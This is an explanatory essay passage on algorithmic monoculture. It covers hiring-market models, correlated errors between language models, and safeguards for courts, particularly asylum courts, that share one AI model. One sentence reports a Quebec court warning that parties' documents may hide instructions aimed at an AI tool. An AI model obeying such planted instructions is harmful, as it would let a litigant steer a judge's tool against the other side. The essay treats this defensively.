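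| This firm uses its evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring her drops from 37.5% to 35%, and the chance that either of them hires her drops from 75% to 70%. With separate evaluators, one firm could find her when the other overlooked her. The combined chance is highest, at 85%, if only one firm uses the algorithm.

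Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under conditions that several standard models of ranking meet, this can happen however good the human evaluators are. There is always some better algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The loss may be small. In one of their examples the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, both firms do better sharing it than both using their evaluators. In the invented example, this happens once the algorithm finds the outstanding candidate more than 75% of the time, though the chance that one of the firms hires her would still be higher if only one used it.

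### Hedden and Raghavan's defence

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later defended monoculture. They argue, in part, that models like this exaggerate the benefits of separate judgment by assuming that separate judges make independent mistakes. But hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. If the two evaluators in the example always made the same mistakes, the chance that either firm hired the outstanding candidate would be only 50%, and both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm.

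Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single adviser can combine what separate advisers know, for instance by averaging their scores. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which every estimate of a candidate's ability contained random error. The firms made the best hires when they all used the average of every firm's estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and less well when they all shared a single estimate. Averaging worked best because each decision drew on all the firms' information.

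An ensemble of language models would gain less than this, because real models make correlated errors, while the simulated firms' errors were independent. The correlation between model families in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* implies that ten forecasters from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for copies of one model.

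Averaging models also cannot supply information that none of them has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether several models that learn from the same data can avoid failing on the same person. They can if their mistakes come from random choices during training, but not if the data are missing something. For example, if one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group, a sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including nobody from it. Every model that learns from that sample may then reject the group's qualified members. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1% would take a sample of about 4,600.

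Hedden and Raghavan accept that an ensemble may be impractical. Pooling the judgment of many hiring managers would mean asking all of them about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Their third argument is that firms have an incentive to limit the damage, because a firm whose rivals all rely on the same algorithm can profit by finding good people the algorithm overlooks. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) likewise finds that hiring can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm instead of just following it. For example, a firm might skip the top candidate because it expects the other firms to pursue her.

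*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) calculates how bad the result can be when firms choose their own sources of hiring advice. If every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the firms' hires will be worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. If the advice is biased, so that a source can be up to twice as likely to put two candidates in the wrong order as in the right one, the guarantee drops to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow with the number of firms.

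### Lost exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think "perhaps the most compelling" objection to monoculture is that people may stop trying options that look bad but are actually good. They model people who arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture everyone sees all earlier results, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results.

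In simulations with 1,000 people, dividing them into more groups made their combined results less likely to point to the wrong option. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that monoculture leads to this mistake more often if the process goes on long enough. The reason is the same as in Zollman's simulations of scientists, where limited contact between them stopped a few unlucky trials from misleading everyone.

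They give several reasons to think the problem is manageable. Companies such as Google and Netflix deliberately show people some less promising results to learn more about those results. A few users who ignore the recommendations may also provide enough variety. In another simulation, firms hired repeatedly from the same 100 candidates. Separate algorithms again did better than a single ordinary one, but an ensemble led to the best hires, and an outside observer could identify the best candidates about as well as with separate algorithms.

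### From hiring to laws and courts

If an adviser is right more often than fifty courts are, their average accuracy goes up when they all follow it. Corbo applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's result to the law and warns that the overall quality of decisions could fall if every legal institution used the same, more accurate algorithm. This does not follow directly from the result, because in the hiring model the second firm cannot hire the candidate that the first has hired, whereas courts can all adopt the best reading of a statute. The result carries over better when several authorities check the same case, as with the dam inspectors, because one can then catch what the others miss.

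But competition for candidates also forces firms to try different people. States, however, can all pass the same bill, so all fifty legislatures can follow the adviser's first choice. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work, but they say their proof gives a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms wherever one person's choice does not limit anyone else's.

The incentive to find what others have missed is also weaker in law. A firm profits from hiring a good employee whom its rivals overlooked, but a legislature that discovers a better bail law gets little reward for it. Markets can also break up a crowd. In the haulage simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, the AI agents crowded onto one firm on the first day. Prices, capacity and ratings then responded to the agents' choices, and how long the crowding lasted depended on how the market worked. Statutes have no price that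 rises as more states copy them.

Mistakes can also do more harm when everyone makes them together. A river may absorb the excess fertiliser from one farm, but it may not if every farm in the valley follows the same bad advice. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models this problem for five types of cereal farming in Morocco. Spreading farms across several prediction models, while limiting the average loss of accuracy to 10%, reduced the estimated cost to society by 11% to 42%. The benefit was smaller when the models' errors were highly dependent on each other. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions about costs, but they suggest that some variety can be worth a small loss of accuracy.

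### Accuracy now or correction later

For laws, the choice is often between being right more often at the start and being able to correct mistakes later. Suppose a rule will last for T years. Jurisdictions that judge separately choose the right version 60% of the time, and after L years, comparing results leads all of them to the right one. A shared adviser is right 80% of the time, but nothing ever exposes its mistakes. On average, a jurisdiction will have the right rule for

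0.6L + (T − L) = T − 0.4L years with separate judgment, and

0.8T years with the shared adviser.

Separate judgment does better if the rule lasts more than twice as long as comparison takes (T > 2L). For example, if comparison takes five years and the rule lasts 20, a jurisdiction will have the right rule for 18 years with separate judgment and 16 with the shared adviser. If the rule lasts only six years, the figures are 4 and 4.8 years, and the adviser does better.

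The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps L at five years and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | When separate judgment does better |
|---|---|
| As above | If the rule lasts more than 10 years |
| The adviser is right 90% of the time | If the rule lasts more than 20 years |
| Comparison works in three cases out of four, and otherwise no jurisdiction changes its rule | If the rule lasts more than 15 years |
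| Comparison works in only half of cases | Never |
| Outcome data expose the adviser's mistakes after 8 years | Never |
| Outcome data expose the adviser's mistakes after 15 years | If the rule lasts more than 10 years |

A shared adviser therefore looks best for practical questions on which officials collect good data, such as how many families join a children's insurance scheme. It also looks better when states are bad at learning from one another. Comparing themselves with other states can mislead them, as when politicians learned that harsh sentencing wins elections. If comparison led every state to the wrong answer in one case out of five, separate judgment would never become as accurate as the shared adviser.

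Outcome data may never expose a moral error, which favours separate judgment, but comparing separate judgments can also be very slow. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, fifty-one years before the Nineteenth Amendment. If L is 51, separate judgment would need more than a century to overtake an adviser that was right 80% of the time. But an adviser would be right far less often than that on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, as most people did on women's suffrage in 1869.

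The example also gives every year equal weight. If a state wrongly executes someone in the second year, correcting its law in the fifth does not help that person. When mistakes are irreversible, accuracy at the start should count for more.

States can make different choices. Suppose 45 follow the adviser and five judge for themselves, with errors independent of the adviser's and of each other's. If the adviser is wrong, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five is right (1 − 0.4⁵), which gives the other states a correct rule to compare with their own. Over 20 years, the 45 would have the right rule for about 19 years on average, and the five for about 18. Both groups do at least as well as they would if every state made the same choice. But each of the five would do better by joining the 45, so each has a reason to leave independent judgment to other states.

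## How could decision-makers who use AI keep their judgments independent?

Since few states will volunteer to judge for themselves, courts and governments may need rules or habits that keep some judgments independent.

Asylum decisions are a good test of such rules, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger. Suppose a federation has ten asylum courts that all use the same AI model to summarise interviews and rate how believable each claim is. Together they hear 2,000 claims a year from people who fear persecution for being gay, and half are well founded. Many of the applicants hid their sexuality for years and mention it late. The model treats the delay as a sign of lying and rates 300 of the 1,000 well-founded claims as weak. Refusals rise in all ten courts, so no court's figures stand out.

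The example is invented, but Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, already uses one shared tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search policy documents. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Specialists checked the summaries before a pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that it is unknown whether the errors fell more heavily on some nationalities or languages. These tools advise officials, not courts, and nobody has shown that they disfavour gay applicants.

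### Keeping AI out of the reasoning

The most direct remedy is to keep AI away from the parts of a decision where its errors matter most. Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts chose this approach in *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026. Under these guidelines, a judge must not use generative AI to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or write the reasons, but may use it to build a timeline from facts she has already identified or to find a passage in a document she supplies. But the courts describe the whole document as recommendations and mention no penalty. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that work on the guidelines became more urgent after a newspaper found nonexistent cases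 in a Quebec ruling.

If judges comply, a shared tool cannot be a common source of error in their reasoning, but it can still affect what they reason about. The Quebec courts allow a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, which records what a witness said without selecting what is relevant or credible. But any summary shorter than the testimony omits something, and if it omits an applicant's explanation for her delay, it damages her credibility without assessing it. The courts require judges to check the summary against the recording, the transcript or their own notes. That would catch the omission, though the courts acknowledge that checking can cancel out the time saved.

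Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, object to outright bans on AI in judges' offices because lawyers will use AI anyway, and judges with no experience of it will be worse at scrutinising what it did. A ban may also fail to stop a clerk from using a chatbot on a personal device.

### Writing down a judgment first

A judge who reaches a view before consulting the tool avoids anchoring on its answer. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana judge who proposed fresh review of AI-assisted rulings, recommends this in *AI in Chambers* (2025), a ten-phase guide for judges' offices that is his own advice, not official policy. In the first phase, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does some research and settles the direction of the analysis without AI. The tool then writes a neutral memo and argues each side, but it drafts a ruling only after the court has chosen a position. People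 check the citations and facts at the end.

Schlegel does not ask the judge to write down her first view, but an optional checklist attached to the Quebec guidelines covers whether she formed her own analysis before using the tool and kept some record of it.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Deciding first can therefore protect people from bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject some good advice.

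People who have committed to an answer still change it after seeing an AI's. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions unrelated to law and then saw an AI system's answers. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

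The table applies these rates to the asylum example. It assumes that judges working alone would wrongly refuse 100 of the 1,000 well-founded claims, that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that they refuse all the unfounded claims either way.

| | Judges ignore the model | Judges switch 36% of the time | Judges switch 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions that the model turns into refusals | 0 | 97 | 221 |
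| Wrong refusals that the model corrects | 0 | 25 | 57 |
| Well-founded claims refused in the end | 100 | 172 | 264 |

Judges may be more stubborn or more tired than the people in a small experiment, but the written record is useful even when it doesn't stop them from switching. In the last column, judges would have turned 221 approvals into refusals and only 57 refusals into approvals. A court that counted these changes by type of claim could notice the pattern without comparing itself with another court. It would have to count them without revealing the judges' deliberations, and judges in a hurry might write only a token line in the record.

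Another option is to hide the model's answer altogether. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions did much better on questions the model got right, but no better on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. Similarly, an asylum court could hide the model's rating from an official and ask him when the applicant first mentioned a partner and what she said about the delay.

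### Using a different model on appeal

If the appeals court uses a different model, it can catch errors that only the first model makes, but not those that models from different companies share. Suppose the second model also misjudges 300 of the 1,000 well-founded claims. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, both would misjudge 90 claims. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, both would misjudge 195.

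Ho and Martin want the judiciary to run a secure testing environment in which judges could put the same question to several models, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the answers with ordinary research. Judges would learn how the tools fail before relying on them in live cases. In one test, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. It analysed a municipal pension law for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found the right law for both states. A judge who ran both tools would have known that something was wrong, but if both had described the pension law, the comparison would have wrongly reassured her.

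The cost looks manageable. Stanford University runs a similar system for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on the models.

Ho and Martin want the courts to negotiate with AI companies as a single buyer and to share workflows that prove useful. This would save money and spread good practice, but every court would then choose from the same short list of models, and many might adopt the same prompts. Schlegel's suggestion that judges' staff keep a library of successful prompts could have the same effect if courts shared their libraries. Differently worded prompts can produce some variety even from one model, so courts would do better to share warnings about errors but write their own prompts.

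Giving trial courts different models would add variety too, but two applicants with the same story might then get different results only because of where they live. This inequality would be of the same kind as in Harris County's bail decisions and would do as little good.

### Leaving some courts without AI

Courts that do not use AI would give the others a basis for comparison. Suppose the federation chooses two of its ten asylum courts by lot and keeps the model out of them, and these two refuse 55% of the claims from gay applicants. If judges in the other eight courts switch 82% of the time, those courts refuse 63%. With 400 such claims a year in the two courts, officials would need about eleven months of decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. If judges switch only 36% of the time, the gap is less than 4 percentage points and officials would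 need nearly five years.

Officials would also have to think to count these claims separately, since the gap could disappear in the figures for all asylum claims. The two courts would have to avoid following the other courts' rulings on late disclosure, because following them would bring the model's error back in as precedent.

The applicants in those two courts would lose whatever good the model does. Such a comparison is also hard to run. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges tried nine specialised AI assistants in the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The court planned a control group but dropped it because the judges using the assistants needed so much support that running both groups seemed unrealistic. Instead, it gave the judges access at different times and relied heavily on surveys. In the final survey, 84% said that the assistants had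 been useful without harming their autonomy, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision, but these answers could not reveal influence that the judges had not noticed.

A cheaper method is to use copies of old cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation of claims that a court may decide without hearing from the defendant. The researchers put two groups in separate rooms, gave everyone 12 randomly assigned cases, and showed only one group an AI tool's recommendations. A federation could do the same with old asylum files without risk to any applicant. But the simulation's participants were less experienced than court staff, and a real test would need people who decide asylum claims for a living.

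Canada's Federal Court, which reviews refugee decisions, will not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. This policy protects the independence of its review, but the court is a poor comparison group because it hears only the cases people bring to it.

### Recording which model gave the advice

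Some AI errors leave visible evidence. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec set aside an arbitrator's award because he had relied on references that did not exist, as BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) explains. An AI tool's unfair credibility rating leaves no such evidence in a judge's ruling, so a log of the tool's output may be the only way to find it. Logging makes a shared error easier to correct, though it does not make anyone's judgment more independent.

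The log has to record the version of the model as well as the product. Early in the Quebec pilot, Microsoft moved its Copilot service to a newer OpenAI model. The assistants' behaviour changed so much that the team had to retest them all, which delayed the start by several weeks. If an asylum court recorded only "Copilot", nobody could tell which decisions came before such a change.

A record of the tool's steps also helps. Ho and Martin had an AI agent analyse a collection of 88,800 public comments on a federal rule change. Its memo was a useful starting point, but the record showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search.

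Suppose judges had switched 82% of the time, and someone discovers the asylum model's flaw a year later. If the courts had logged the model's ratings and the judges' first views, they could reopen the 221 refusals in which a judge changed her mind after seeing the rating. Without those records, they would have to review all 1,264 refusals. Either way, some of the people refused might already be back in the country they fled.

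Researchers could also search the published decisions. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used language models, with human checks, to sort 600 decisions of Canada's Federal Court. In the 555 that reviewed refugee decisions, the grounds of the claim were unclear in 20, but whether the person had claimed late was unclear in 172. A similar search could find most cases about gay applicants, but might miss many in which delay mattered. It would not show which judges had used AI unless they had mentioned it.

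Official rules often don't require even that. In August 2025, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the US immigration courts, issued guidance on generative AI. AILA's *EOIR Policy Memorandum (PM 25-40) on Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports that EOIR neither prohibits generative AI in its proceedings nor requires anyone to disclose it, but individual judges and courts may make their own orders. When the memorandum was issued, the Chief Immigration Judge's office and the Board of Immigration Appeals had not yet adopted uniform positions (EOIR, 2025). Courts can therefore try different rules, but someone looking for cases affected by a faulty model might find no record of its use.

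### Letting each side attack the advice

Like rival agencies, opposing lawyers have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, and they can bring in information the shared adviser lacked. An asylum applicant's lawyer could point out that the model's summary left out her client's explanation for the delay.

She can do this only if she sees the summary. According to a legal opinion on the British tools, reported by the immigration-law service EIN, asylum seekers do not see the tools' output and apparently do not learn that officials are using AI. The Quebec courts advise judges against using AI to obtain outside information or analysis that might influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to argue about it. The same principle would support giving an applicant the summary of her interview.

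Opposing briefs help less if the judge relies on an AI model to read them. In an experiment based on a real case about TikTok, Ho and Martin asked a model a question that misdescribed an earlier ruling, and its answer reasoned from the false description. They also had a model suggest questions for the judges to ask. The questions focused on each issue about as much as the briefs did, whereas judges often ask about what the parties have avoided. The Quebec courts also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to an AI tool.

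The main drawback of this remedy is that it needs good lawyers on both sides, and many people cannot afford one. An applicant's lawyer also sees one refusal at a time, and each can look like an ordinary disagreement about credibility. A refugee organisation that has handled a hundred such claims is more likely to notice that all ten courts hold late disclosure against applicants. Courts could let such organisations file briefs and could give them anonymised figures on the model's ratings.

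### Training models to fail on different people

Developers might also be able to train several models that rarely all misjudge the same person. In the analysis in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, models trained on separate samples of data make independent errors. As with the dam inspectors, three such models that each have a 20% chance of misjudging an applicant will all misjudge her only 0.8% of the time.

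Dividing a fixed amount of data usually makes each model less accurate. Suppose a model trained on all past asylum cases would misjudge 10% of claims, while two models trained on half the cases each would misjudge 15%. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 2.25% of claims. But they would disagree about 25.5%, so dividing the data would help only if a judge had time to examine those claims carefully.

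The benefit also shrinks if developers build both models on the same base model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a base model has a blind spot about late disclosure. If it does, any model built on it misjudges such a claim 90% of the time. Otherwise, the error rate is 5%. Two models with independent bases will both misjudge the claim 4.8% of the time. If they share a base, the figure is 16.4%. Retraining the final models generally cannot repair a blind spot in the base they share.

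These results are theoretical, and they assume that the training data contain the right answers. An asylum model would probably learn from past decisions, and *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) warns that these may be biased. If judges throughout the federation used to disbelieve people who disclosed their sexuality late, both models would learn the same mistake from their halves of the data, and they would agree. To correct it, someone would have to decide a sample of the old claims again, using evidence the original judges lacked, such as research on why people stay silent or reports of what happened to those the courts sent back.
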